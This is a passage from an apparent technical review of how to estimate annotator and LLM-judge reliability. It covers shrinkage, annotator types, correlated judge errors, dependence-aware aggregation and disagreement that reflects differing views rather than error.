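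The main test used PRISM, a collection of conversations with language models, with ratings from 1,394 people who had given at least six each. The errors below are root-mean-square errors on ratings that the fit had not used:

| Conversion from reward to rating | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.6% |

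Most of the 8.58% reduction therefore comes from giving each rater their own line, and shrinkage reduces the remaining error by only about 1.7%. Shrinkage matters more for people with few ratings. Separate lines need about 20 ratings per person to match the common line without shrinkage, but only five with it. At about three ratings per person, the common line is still better than separate lines, with or without shrinkage.

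Nearly all the benefit comes from the offsets. Shrinking only the offsets reduces the error by 7.46%, while shrinking only the slopes reduces it by 0.74%. The benefit from the offsets appears even when the reward scores are shuffled so that they carry no information. Raj's method therefore mainly corrects for raters' generosity rather than their accuracy. It doesn't improve predictions of which of two answers a rater prefers, because a line with a positive slope keeps the answers in the same order. These predictions were 68.3% accurate with and without the correction.

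The correction made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. Shrinkage reduces the average error, but it pulls people with unusual views and short records towards the majority. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters when their views matter for policy.

Results on other base models were mixed. In one experiment, Raj trained reward models to predict how coherent an answer is, using HelpSteer2 and grouping the data by prompt instead of by rater. The error fell by 42% with Phi-3-medium-14B and by 20% with Mistral-Small-22B, but rose by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. When the reward models were trained on verbosity, predictions of coherence improved by 42% to 43% with all four. The group averages are the same for every base model, so the failures probably come from the reward scores and not from shrinkage in general. On PRISM, three different base models all gave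 an improvement.

Data can also violate the assumption that raters are normally distributed around the mean. Raj derives a formula that uses a small pilot sample to predict the benefit. It was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four datasets with continuous ratings. On MultiPref, whose preferences have only a few ordered levels, it predicted a reduction of 18.0%, but the actual reduction was 0.5%.

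### Types of annotators and items

Another compromise is to sort annotators into a few types and assume that everyone of the same type has the same skills. In *A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing*, Kim, Lee and Chung give every item a type too. The probability of a correct answer to a yes-or-no question then depends only on the annotator's type and the item's type. They also assume that no annotator is worse than chance, which rules out label swapping.

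Their method begins by asking every annotator to label the same random set of items. It gives each pair of annotators one point for every item on which they agree and subtracts one for every disagreement. If annotators err independently, the expected score per item is the average, over item types, of

(2a − 1)(2b − 1)

where a and b are the two annotators' accuracies on that type. Take the earlier medical and legal specialists, with accuracies of 0.9 on their own subject and 0.6 on the other. If the two kinds of question are equally common, two medical specialists score (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34 per item, while a medical and a legal specialist score 0.16. A clustering algorithm can use this gap to find the types, although it has to know how many there are.

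The theory requires any two annotators of the same type to have a higher similarity score than any two of different types. This works for specialists who are equally good overall, but it can fail when one type is better than another on every task. Suppose experts are right 90% of the time on everything and novices 60%. Two novices score 0.04, while an expert and a novice score 0.16, so a novice would seem to belong with the experts rather than with other novices.

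Once the types are known, the method can pool the records of everyone in a cluster. If 25 annotators of the same type have each labelled 20 legal questions, the estimate of that type's accuracy on them is based on 500 labels. Knowing the types also makes the annotators' answers more useful. Kim, Lee and Chung give a formula for how many labels per item are enough to keep the error rate below a chosen level when all the reliabilities are known. For equal numbers of medical and legal specialists and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives about 20 labels per item. If we ignore the types and treat every annotator as right 75% of the time, it gives about 32.

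This saving depends on clustering, which needs a set of items that the whole crowd has labelled. Large crowdsourcing projects, where most pairs of annotators share no items, don't have such a set unless the organisers plan for one. The model also doesn't allow for differences between annotators of the same type, so a careless medical specialist gets the same score as a careful one.

Kim, Lee and Chung collected labels for photographs of athletes from four sports and images from four film genres. They found that an annotator's reliability varied widely with the sport or genre. In projects like these, the item types are known in advance, so only the annotators need clustering.

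### Logical relations between tasks

Sometimes the true labels on different tasks constrain one another. Suppose one annotator answers "is it a city?" and "is it an animal?" for each of many phrases. Nothing is both, so whenever the annotator answers yes to both, at least one answer is wrong. If this happens for 6% of phrases, the annotator's two error rates must add up to at least 6%. This bound holds without a second annotator or any assumption that errors are independent.

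Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, combine such contradictions with agreement between classifiers. They use two kinds of relation:

- **Mutual exclusion:** a phrase that names a city cannot name an animal.
- **Subsumption:** a phrase that names a cat must also name an animal.

The method writes these relations as rules, along with others stating that a classifier's answer matches the truth unless the classifier is making an error. It gives every statement a value between 0 and 1 and looks for the true labels and error rates that violate the rules least.

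The relations can also prevent label swapping, which the rules about agreement cannot. If seven categories exclude one another, at most one can be true of a phrase. Reversing all the labels would make at least six true, which breaks the rule. With only two categories, swapping may still be possible. For example, if every phrase names either a city or an animal, the reversed labels never break the rule. Platanios and colleagues therefore add a weak preference for believing the classifiers.

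They tested the method on about 554,000 phrases and six classifiers from NELL, a system that collects facts from the web. One test used seven mutually exclusive categories, and the other used eleven categories with both kinds of relation. The first two columns of results give the error in the estimated error rates, summed over a category's classifiers. The other columns give the area under the precision-recall curve for the inferred labels, where higher is better.

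| Method | Error, 7 categories | Error, 11 categories | Labels, 7 categories | Labels, 11 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With logical relations | 0.152 | 0.180 | 0.508 | 0.615 |
| Best result without them | 0.229 | 0.291 | 0.452 | 0.477 |
| Majority vote | 0.238 | 0.303 | 0.372 | 0.447 |

An error of 0.152 divided among six classifiers is about 2.5 percentage points each. The relations may not account for all of the improvement, because the methods in the second row also differ in other ways. The new method also estimated error rates more accurately than its competitors on two other datasets, which had no relations. Running the new method on the NELL data with the relations removed would have separated the effect of the relations from the effect of the other differences.

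Contradictions reveal only some errors. A classifier that labels a lake as a river, and gives it no other label, is wrong but doesn't contradict itself. Many annotation projects also have no strict relations between labels. For example, an answer can be both helpful and rude.

### Correlated quality in AGORA

Helpfulness and politeness may still be correlated. Ahn's AGORA uses such correlations to combine ratings from several language-model judges. It fits a graded response model with a discrimination αⱼₜ and a set of thresholds for each judge j on each dimension t. The model links each item's hidden qualities across dimensions but, like REALM, doesn't link a judge's reliability on one dimension to its reliability on another.

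AGORA assumes that an item's qualities on the different dimensions follow a multivariate normal distribution. Each quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a matrix R holds the correlations between them. Suppose the correlation between coherence and relevance is 0.6, and we know that a summary's coherence is 1, or one standard deviation above average. Before looking at any ratings of relevance, we should expect a relevance of 0.6, with a variance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If the ratings of relevance alone point to 0 with an error variance of 0.5, the combined estimate is

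(0.6/0.64 + 0/0.5) / (1/0.64 + 1/0.5) = 0.26

Without the correlation it would be 0. The correlation also reduces its variance from 0.33 to 0.28. More accurate quality estimates help AGORA estimate each judge's discrimination, so the dimensions contribute something to one another's reliability estimates.

Linking qualities is more practical than linking skills because there is more data for estimating the correlation. With five judges, there would be only five pairs of values for estimating how skill on one dimension relates to skill on another. Every item helps estimate the correlation between two qualities, and even a small evaluation set has dozens of items.

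The fitting procedure is a form of EM:

1. **Start** with a discrimination of 1 for every judge and no correlation between dimensions.
2. **E-step.** For each item and dimension, calculate how probable each of 150 possible quality values is, given the ratings. Then draw 300 combinations of values across the dimensions, and give more weight to combinations that are likely under R.
3. **M-step.** Refit each judge's discrimination and thresholds on each dimension separately. A penalty keeps the discriminations from becoming extremely large.
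4. **Update R** from the weighted combinations, after shrinking it towards no correlation. With 50 items and four dimensions, the data get a weight of 50/55.
5. **Repeat** steps 2 to 4 for 12 rounds.

A judge's influence on the final score is roughly proportional to the square of their discrimination. If two judges use the scale in the same way but one has twice the discrimination, that judge's ratings count about four times as much. A judge who rates at random has almost no influence.

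Ahn tested AGORA on summaries (SummEval, with four dimensions), chatbot replies (Topical-Chat, with six) and translations (WMT22, with one). Ahn drew 100 random pools of five judges from a set of ten language models. The table shows the average rank correlation between the combined scores and human ratings, using either 50 items or the full dataset.

| Method | SummEval: 50 | 1,600 | Topical-Chat: 50 | 360 | WMT22: 50 | 19,725 |
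|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | .518 | .543 | .715 | .703 | .441 | .434 |
| Mean without highest and lowest | .536 | .558 | .718 | .705 | .439 | .438 |
| Dawid-Skene | .514 | .561 | .702 | .717 | .420 | .438 |
| AGORA, thresholds only | .527 | .551 | .713 | .703 | .445 | .435 |
| AGORA, dimensions not linked | .540 | .564 | .723 | .718 | .450 | .439 |
| AGORA | .545 | .568 | .728 | .729 | .450 | .439 |

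With 50 items, AGORA beats the mean by a small margin, 0.009 to 0.027, but does so in at least 95% of the pools on every dataset. On SummEval, dropping the highest and lowest rating for each item achieves two thirds of AGORA's improvement.

Linking the dimensions adds 0.005 on SummEval and Topical-Chat with 50 items, and nothing on WMT22, which has only one dimension. Ahn presents the link as helpful when items are scarce, but on Topical-Chat it adds more with all 360 items (0.011). This may be because 50 items are too few to estimate the 15 correlations among six dimensions precisely.

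Dawid-Skene does worse than the mean on all three datasets with 50 items, but better on all three with the full data. With five rating levels, it has to estimate 20 values from each judge's 50 ratings. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Ahn ran Dawid-Skene to convergence without smoothing, whereas AGORA uses its penalty. A smoothed version might have done better on 50 items.

Ahn's theory supports the general pattern. AGORA's estimation error shrinks as items are added, but the mean's disadvantage doesn't, so AGORA eventually overtakes the mean. The more the judges differ in reliability, the fewer items this takes. Suppose five judges' ratings correlate with true quality at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. In a simplified one-dimensional model, AGORA then has an even chance of beating the mean with 23 items and a 90% chance with 53. If the judges differed half as much, it would need about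 four times as many items. If all the judges were equally reliable, the mean would be the better choice.

Ahn compares the model with Dawid-Skene in a case where both are correct because quality takes only as many values as there are rating levels. In one example with five levels, Dawid-Skene needs about 12 times as many items to reach the same accuracy, and with three levels it needs about 3.6 times as many. These ratios are for large samples, and Ahn checked them in simulations with at least 2,000 items, so they don't show how the methods compare with 50 items.

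The ablation doesn't show whether reliability needs to vary by dimension. It compares AGORA with a version in which all judges have the same discrimination, but not with one in which each judge has a single discrimination for all dimensions. With 50 items, a version with one discrimination per judge might do as well as AGORA or better, because each discrimination would be estimated from four or six times as many ratings.

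AGORA's link between dimensions also assumes that a judge's errors on one dimension don't carry over to another. But judges may form one overall impression and let it influence every rating. Their ratings of coherence and relevance would then be correlated even if the qualities themselves weren't, and AGORA would overestimate the correlation in R. Comparing judges can reveal this. If errors don't carry over, a judge's coherence ratings should be no more closely related to their own relevance ratings than to the relevance ratings of an equally reliable judge.

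### Assumptions compared

| Method | What carries over between tasks | What that buys | Data that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM's matrix | Only what the language model learns | Weights for specialists, with no assumption about how skills are related | Lower accuracy on a task than from training on it alone for as many steps |
| Hui-Walter | Every annotator's error rates, exactly | Error rates from two annotators, if class frequencies differ | Different error rates on each task when a third annotator makes separate estimates possible |
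| Shrinkage | Part of an annotator's skill, if skills are correlated (PEBS shares information only between raters) | Steadier estimates from short records | Worse predictions on new labels than the unshrunk estimates give |
| Latent types | A fixed profile of skills for each type | Pooled records for everyone of the same type | Clear differences on one task between annotators of the same type with long records |
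| Logical relations | Rules connecting the true labels | Evidence of errors from a single annotator, and sometimes protection against label swapping | Gold items that break the rules |
| AGORA | Correlations between an item's qualities | Slightly better scores for items | A closer relation between one judge's ratings on two dimensions than between those of equally reliable judges |

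## Correlated errors and disagreement that is not error

Most of the methods so far treat agreement between annotators, or between an annotator and a model, as evidence of accuracy. But annotators can also agree because they make the same mistakes or hold the same opinions.

### What shared errors do to the estimates

Suppose three annotators answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 80% of the time. The three-annotator formula uses r, which is twice a pair's agreement rate minus 1. If errors are independent, r is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for every pair, and the formula correctly returns 0.8 for each annotator.

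Now suppose annotators 1 and 2 have picked up the same bad habit, so they are both wrong on 15% of questions instead of 4%. Each is still right 80% of the time, but they now agree on 90% of questions, so r₁₂ is 0.8. The formula gives

c₁² = c₂² = 0.8 × 0.36 / 0.36 = 0.8

c₃² = 0.36 × 0.36 / 0.8 = 0.162

| Annotator | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

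These estimates also distort the inferred labels. When the pair agrees and annotator 3 disagrees, the estimates give the pair a 99% probability of being right. The true probability is 56%, because the pair is right and annotator 3 wrong on 0.75 × 0.2 = 15% of questions, and the reverse holds on 0.15 × 0.8 = 12%. Using the true accuracy of 0.8 for all three annotators, but still assuming independence, would lower the 99% only to 80%.

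As in the two-forum example, the equations fit exactly, so more items would not reveal the problem. A fourth annotator adds spare equations, but they may not identify who shares errors. Suppose the fourth annotator is also right 80% of the time and errs independently. If the two classes are equally common and errors are symmetric, these two explanations predict the same frequency for every combination of four answers:

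| | Annotators 1 and 2 | Annotators 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| True explanation | Accuracy 0.80, shared errors | Accuracy 0.80, independent errors |
| Alternative | Accuracy 0.95, independent errors | Accuracy 0.70, shared errors |

The labels show that some annotators share errors, but not which ones. About 30 gold items would usually be enough to tell whether annotator 1's accuracy is 0.95 or 0.80.

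### Nine language models as judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much language models share errors. Nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

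The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. Kohli converted this into an effective panel size with a formula from survey statistics, where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

By this measure, the nine judges are equivalent to about two independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

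All nine judges were right on 290 sentence pairs and wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one pair. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs, so on 29 of the 51 they all gave the same wrong answer. An agreement-based method would assign its highest confidence to these 29 wrong labels.

Majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, the best single judge 71.8%, and Dawid-Skene 70.7%. In a simulation where judges had the same confusion matrices but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. The effective panel size was also between 2.0 and 2.5 on two other sentence datasets and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers.

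Choosing judges from different developers only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors. The average correlation was 0.39 between models from different developers and about 0.44 between models from the same one. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. All nine models are now old, and newer ones may share more or fewer errors.

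### Shared difficulty

Annotators who never influence one another can still have correlated errors if some items are harder than others. Suppose everyone is right on 95% of easy items and 65% of hard ones, and half the items are hard. Everyone's overall accuracy is 80%, and their errors are independent within each kind of item. But r is 0.9² = 0.81 on easy items and 0.3² = 0.09 on hard ones, which averages to 0.45, whereas errors that were independent across all items would give 0.6² = 0.36. The three-annotator formula therefore estimates everyone's accuracy at 84%.

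This is less harmful than the shared habit because it inflates every annotator's score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Item response models can also account for it through their difficulty parameters.

Kohli used disagreement among the 100 people to measure each item's difficulty, then estimated how much of the judges' correlation came from difficulty. Dividing the items into three levels of difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the simulated and actual accuracy of the panel, and ten levels explained 13.5%. Shuffling each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty reduced the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.06. However, an item that is easy for people but hard for language models counts as easy in this analysis, so difficulty specific to language models could explain much of the rest.

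### Models that allow for dependence

The simplest solution is to group annotators who tend to make the same errors. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes a version of Dawid-Skene that does this, grouping, for example, people who had similar training. Some earlier models nest groups within larger groups. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) argue in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that this doesn't suit language models, because their training data, architectures and prompts overlap in more complicated ways.

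Their own model has a term for every pair of judges. Let Jⱼ be 1 if judge j answers yes and 0 otherwise. For a given true label,

log P(answers) = Σⱼ hⱼJⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖ JⱼJₖ + constant

where the second sum runs over all pairs. The number hⱼ sets how readily judge j says yes and depends on the true label. Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to say yes together more than their separate tendencies would explain.

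If W is the same for both true labels, the best way to combine the answers is still a weighted vote, but the weights account for redundancy among the judges. If W depends on the true label, the amount of agreement is also evidence about that label. Balasubramanian and colleagues give an extreme example in which each judge says yes half the time, whatever the true label is. When the true label is yes, most of the judges give the same answer, which may be yes or no. When the true label is no, their answers are split about evenly. No single judge's answer is informative, but with enough judges the size of the majority reveals the true label almost perfectly.

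They tested the model with six language models as judges, fitting it without true labels. These are the accuracies:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Same W for both labels | Different W for each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Correctness of a summary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

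Their theorems compare the best possible rules when the true model is known, but don't show that fitting the model without true labels recovers it. With a different W for each label, K judges give K(K + 1) + 1 unknowns, so at least five judges are needed to have as many free frequencies as unknowns. With the same W for both labels, four judges give 15 unknowns and 15 free frequencies. The solution still isn't unique, because both explanations in the four-annotator example are models of this kind.

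Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, assume instead that judges respond to an item's quality and also to hidden *confounders*, such as its length. They offer two versions with different requirements:

- **The tensor version**, for categorical labels, needs three groups of judges whose scores are independent once quality and the confounders are fixed. It then uses three-way frequencies, with a group in place of each annotator.
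- **The spectral version**, for continuous scores, uses only pairwise relationships. It requires the hidden factors to be independent, to differ in strength and to affect the judges in orthogonal patterns.

Neither version can identify which factor is quality from the scores alone. Zhao and colleagues assume it is the factor that accounts for the most shared variation between judges. If every judge responded more to length than to quality, this rule would select length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items when the assumption is doubtful.

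They compared both versions with Dawid-Skene and two other methods that assume conditional independence. GLAD adds item difficulty, and MACE is designed to detect spammers. The judges were between 11 and 20 small language models. CivilComments is about toxicity, and the other datasets are about which of two responses is better or safer. The table shows accuracy:

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | MACE | CARE, tensor | CARE, spectral |
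|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena | 0.517 | 0.546 | 0.510 | 0.550 | 0.564 | 0.580 |
| CivilComments | 0.691 | 0.735 | 0.695 | 0.732 | 0.749 | 0.778 |
| PKU-Better | 0.701 | 0.551 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.779 | 0.691 |
| PKU-Safer | 0.698 | 0.548 | 0.671 | 0.735 | 0.731 | 0.690 |
| SHP | 0.626 | 0.612 | 0.644 | 0.580 | 0.695 | 0.543 |
| Summarize | 0.600 | 0.705 | 0.718 | 0.706 | 0.814 | 0.695 |

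The tensor version beat all four older methods on five of the six datasets. The spectral version beat them all on only two and was the worst method on SHP. Dawid-Skene scored 15 points below majority vote on both PKU datasets, a kind of failure that correlated judges can cause.

Kohli argues that the problem is the judges rather than how their votes are combined, and expects methods like CARE to hit the same limit. But Kohli tested only Dawid-Skene and two kinds of weighted vote, and the gains in both tables suggest that modelling dependence can help a lot. It can't help much when the judges are unanimous. To correct one of Kohli's 29 unanimous mistakes, a rule that uses only the nine votes would also have to overturn every other unanimous vote for the same answer, and 290 of the 319 unanimous votes were right.

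Traganitis and Giannakis consider annotators who may cooperate to give wrong answers. Their method uses agreement rates to divide the annotators into two groups. For a question with K possible answers, it requires more than K² honest annotators with distinct skills and independent errors, which means at least five for a yes-or-no question and at least 26 for a five-point scale. To identify the honest group, it also needs one annotator known to be honest, or the assumption that most are. The four-annotator example needs the same kind of outside information.

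### Disagreement as error and as difference in view

Some of the answers counted as wrong in Kohli's study may not be mistakes. On 22 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, fewer than half of the 100 people had chosen the answer Kohli counted as correct. Across the 51 items, an average of 35% of people chose the same answer as the judges.

Dataset builders long assumed that each item has one correct label and treated disagreement as noise, according to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026). It cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persists as researchers collect more ratings. If the disagreement were only noise around a single answer, more ratings should make that answer clearer.

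*Beyond Majority Voting* lists three sources of disagreement:

- problems with the annotation process, such as unclear guidelines or careless annotators
- ambiguity in the text
- differences in perspective, which can depend on people's backgrounds

A reliability model attributes all three to annotators' errors, or to item difficulty if it models difficulty. Davani and colleagues instead give each annotator their own prediction head, which keeps a minority's answers visible. Gordon and colleagues (2022) proposed *jury learning*, which selects a juror from each of several groups. This makes explicit the choice of whose views count.

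### How a reliability model scores a consistent minority

Suppose ten people judge 100 comments. Everyone agrees that 30 are toxic and 50 are fine. The other 20 use a slang word that seven people find offensive and three don't. Each person applies their own standard perfectly.

Dawid-Skene can fit these labels by treating the 20 disputed comments as toxic. The seven then have perfect accuracy, while the three appear to miss 20 of the 50 toxic comments, for an overall accuracy of 0.80. An annotator who shares the majority's view but answers wrongly at random 15% of the time would score 0.85, and so would rank above the three, even though they made no careless mistakes.

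The scores also depend on who took part. If seven of the ten people had found the slang acceptable, they would have had perfect scores and the other three would have seemed to make mistakes.

The model cannot distinguish a shared view from a shared error. The three annotators, like the pair with the bad habit, agree with one another more often than expected from their estimated accuracies. A dependence model could detect this excess agreement, but it could not determine whether the three have misread the guidelines or understand the slang better than the other seven.

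### Two reliable panels that disagree

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found a real case of two groups that are each consistent but hardly agree with one another. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems for 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each summary on four dimensions. Narayanan had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rate the same summaries and compared its ratings with each panel's average. The table shows correlations:

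| Dimension | Model and experts | Model and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The model seems to be a fairly good judge when measured against the experts' ratings, but nearly useless when measured against the crowdworkers'. The experts' ratings predict the crowdworkers' no better than the model's do, so a weak model doesn't explain the gap. Smaller versions of Qwen mostly agreed less with the experts, but their agreement with the crowdworkers was always close to zero.

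Random noise doesn't explain the disagreement either. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of a panel's average rating was between 0.71 and 0.96 for the experts and about 0.83 for the crowdworkers. The two panels were responding to different things. The system that wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the news article instead.

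We can use Narayanan's figures to predict what a model with one hidden quality score would infer from all eight people's ratings. On coherence, two crowdworkers' ratings correlate at about 0.49, two experts' at about 0.56, and the two panels' averages are almost uncorrelated. Because there are five crowdworkers and only three experts, the crowdworkers account for more of the shared variation. The hidden score would therefore probably follow the crowdworkers' common standard, and the model would estimate that the experts rate almost at random. With five experts and three crowdworkers, the score would probably follow the experts' standard instead.

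Narayanan doesn't conclude that the crowdworkers lacked skill. The experts rated the summaries twice and could see one another's first ratings before the second round, while the crowdworkers rated them once. The study can't separate the effect of this difference in procedure from the effect of expertise, and it covers only one dataset.

### When down-weighting is justified

Down-weighting annotators is easiest to justify when someone could check the answer. If a biopsy shows that a tumour is present, a radiologist who reported a clear scan was wrong, however consistently they apply their own standard. Giving less weight to annotators who often make such mistakes improves the labels without discounting anyone's legitimate view.

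*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes noise, which is disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions, from signal, which is disagreement that arises when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. It recommends recording the signal.

Preference and harm ratings are harder to classify because they can serve different purposes. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. Suppose a company asks people whether a chatbot's answer is harmful:

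- **Extension:** annotators apply the company's own policy to new cases. The company can fairly test them against its own labels and discount those who depart from the policy.
- **Evidence:** annotators help to establish a fact. If the fact is whether the answer could injure someone, agreement is a reasonable test of skill. If it is what the public thinks, annotators should disagree as much as the public does.
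- **Authority:** annotators decide, as a representative group, what the chatbot should do. Agreement isn't a fair test of an annotator here, and down-weighting dissenters changes who decides.

The same score can therefore be useful in one project and harmful in another. If 30% of annotators find the slang acceptable because 30% of users do, training on the most probable label removes their view. But treating all annotators equally also counts answers that represent nobody's view, because some people who rate harm are careless or misunderstand the question. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. A company could then weight annotators by accuracy for factual errors but not for offensiveness.

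### Repeat ratings

One way to separate carelessness from a difference in view is to ask the same person the same question twice. In the slang example, the three people in the minority would give the same answer both times. The careless annotator, who answers wrongly 15% of the time, would repeat an answer 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. Ranking by consistency would therefore put the minority above the careless annotator, reversing their order in the accuracy scores.

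Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such inconsistency by comparing ratings that the same person gave to very similar items. They used two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rated a chatbot's replies, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful prompts were. The two ratings in a comparison differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

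They then examined 44 cases in which someone had rated identical PRISM items at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 reflected no real opinion, usually because the content was too trivial to have one about. In another 14, people seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, such as whether a neutral reply about a celebrity was balanced or evasive. Only one case seemed to reflect a genuine view that was still unsettled.

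Removing inconsistent annotators can change the results considerably. In PluriHarms, it reversed the majority's harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so the filter tended to remove more lenient ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the difference in consistency, so the filter didn't clearly remove one social group.

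The link between consistency and severity may be partly an effect of the scale. Someone who rates nearly every prompt above 90 can't give two ratings 15 points apart, and so counts as consistent even without thinking carefully about the prompts. Removing inconsistent annotators would then favour people who use the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models trained on such ratings.

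Repeat ratings also can't show differences in interpretation. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and both may apply their own meaning consistently. An annotator who answers "fine" to every item is also perfectly consistent.

### Explanations

Asking annotators to explain their labels helps distinguish errors from real disagreement. Chew and colleagues analysed VariErr, a dataset in which four people labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a reason for each label. Two months later, the same people judged whether each label and reason made sense, without knowing who had written them. If someone rejects their own earlier label and reason, the label was probably a mistake. If they still accept a label that differs from the majority's, it is more likely to reflect a different reading.

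Chew and colleagues fitted separate models of how often annotators departed from the consensus label and how often they later rejected their own labels. They estimated that a typical annotator departed from the consensus on about 18% of typical items but rejected only about 7% of their own labels. Annotators therefore still stood by many of the labels that a reliability model would count as errors.

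The odds that an annotator departed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on unambiguous ones, but the odds that annotators rejected their own annotations were only 0.68 times as high. The first figure is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues used the annotations to decide which items were ambiguous. The second suggests that annotators were, if anything, more satisfied with their own readings of ambiguous items.

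Some annotators also accepted each other's labels more often than their general strictness would explain. Chew and colleagues take this as a sign of shared interpretations, but note that a shared shortcut, such as relying too much on words that appear in both sentences, would have the same effect. With only four annotators, the estimates of how much people differ are very rough.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds instead of asking them for more work. The model is designed to remove random errors while keeping systematic differences between groups. On simulated data, it recovered the correct labels better than traditional methods when groups really did disagree. The model needs background information that many datasets don't include, and it is likely to miss differences in view that don't follow the recorded groups.

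### How projects assign items

Reliability scores also assume that projects assign items without regard to difficulty, or that the model corrects for it. Suppose a hospital sends difficult scans to a specialist and routine ones to a junior doctor. Their true accuracies are as follows:

| | Routine scans | Difficult scans |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Junior doctor | 0.95 | 0.60 |

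The specialist is better on both kinds of scan. But the specialist labeled only difficult scans and has a measured accuracy of 0.80, while the junior doctor's is 0.95. They labeled no scans in common, so we can't tell from the labels how much of the gap comes from the scans and how much from the doctors. Chew and colleagues warn of the same problem when annotators label few of the same items.

Scoring annotators by their agreement with a classifier can make the problem worse, because the classifier is also less accurate on difficult scans. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of routine scans and 60% of difficult ones, and its errors are independent of the doctors'. On a yes-or-no question, it would agree with the junior doctor on 90.5% of scans and with the specialist on only 56%. A method like REALM would give the specialist's labels little weight on the scans where the hospital most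 needs them.

Assigning scans at random would solve the problem but waste the specialist's time. A solution that takes less of that time is to send both doctors a small random sample that includes both kinds of scan, and base the comparison on it.

### How annotators change over time

Most of these models also assume that an annotator's reliability stays the same. But people learn from practice and get tired, and a language model's behaviour can change when its developer updates it. Suppose an annotator answers yes-or-no questions with an accuracy of 0.6 in the first half of a project and 0.9 in the second. A model with a single accuracy for each annotator would use the average, 0.75, so each label would multiply the odds of the chosen answer by 3. The correct factors are 1.5 for the early labels and 9 for the later ones.

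If an annotator did all the legal questions in the first half of a project and all the medical ones in the second, a reliability matrix would make them look like a medical specialist, even if they were equally good at both subjects and had only gained experience. Mixing the tasks throughout the project would avoid this, and recording when the annotator gave each label would help detect it.

Changes over time can also create correlated errors. Suppose all annotators see the items in the same order and get tired, and their accuracy falls from 0.95 in the first half to 0.65 in the second. The items in the second half then look harder, and the three-annotator formula estimates everyone's accuracy as 0.84 instead of the true average of 0.80, as in the example of easy and hard items. Giving each annotator a different random order would stop their tiredness from affecting the same items.

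## Reading and checking a learned expertise score

A fitted model gives each annotator a single score or one score per task. A project might use these scores to choose annotators, weight labels in training, report how many labels are wrong, or assign people to work they have never done. Each use needs different evidence, and a score that is good enough for one can be badly wrong for another.

### Four uses of a score

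| Use | What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking annotators on a task | Better annotators get higher scores | The same order on gold items, with gaps larger than the uncertainty |
| Weighting labels in training | The weights improve the model | Higher accuracy on gold test items than with equal weights, or with the same weights shuffled among annotators |
| Estimating accuracy | The score, once converted, equals the share of correct labels | A match with gold accuracy in value as well as order |
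| Predicting skill on a new task | Skill carries over between tasks | Good predictions for a task left out of the fit |

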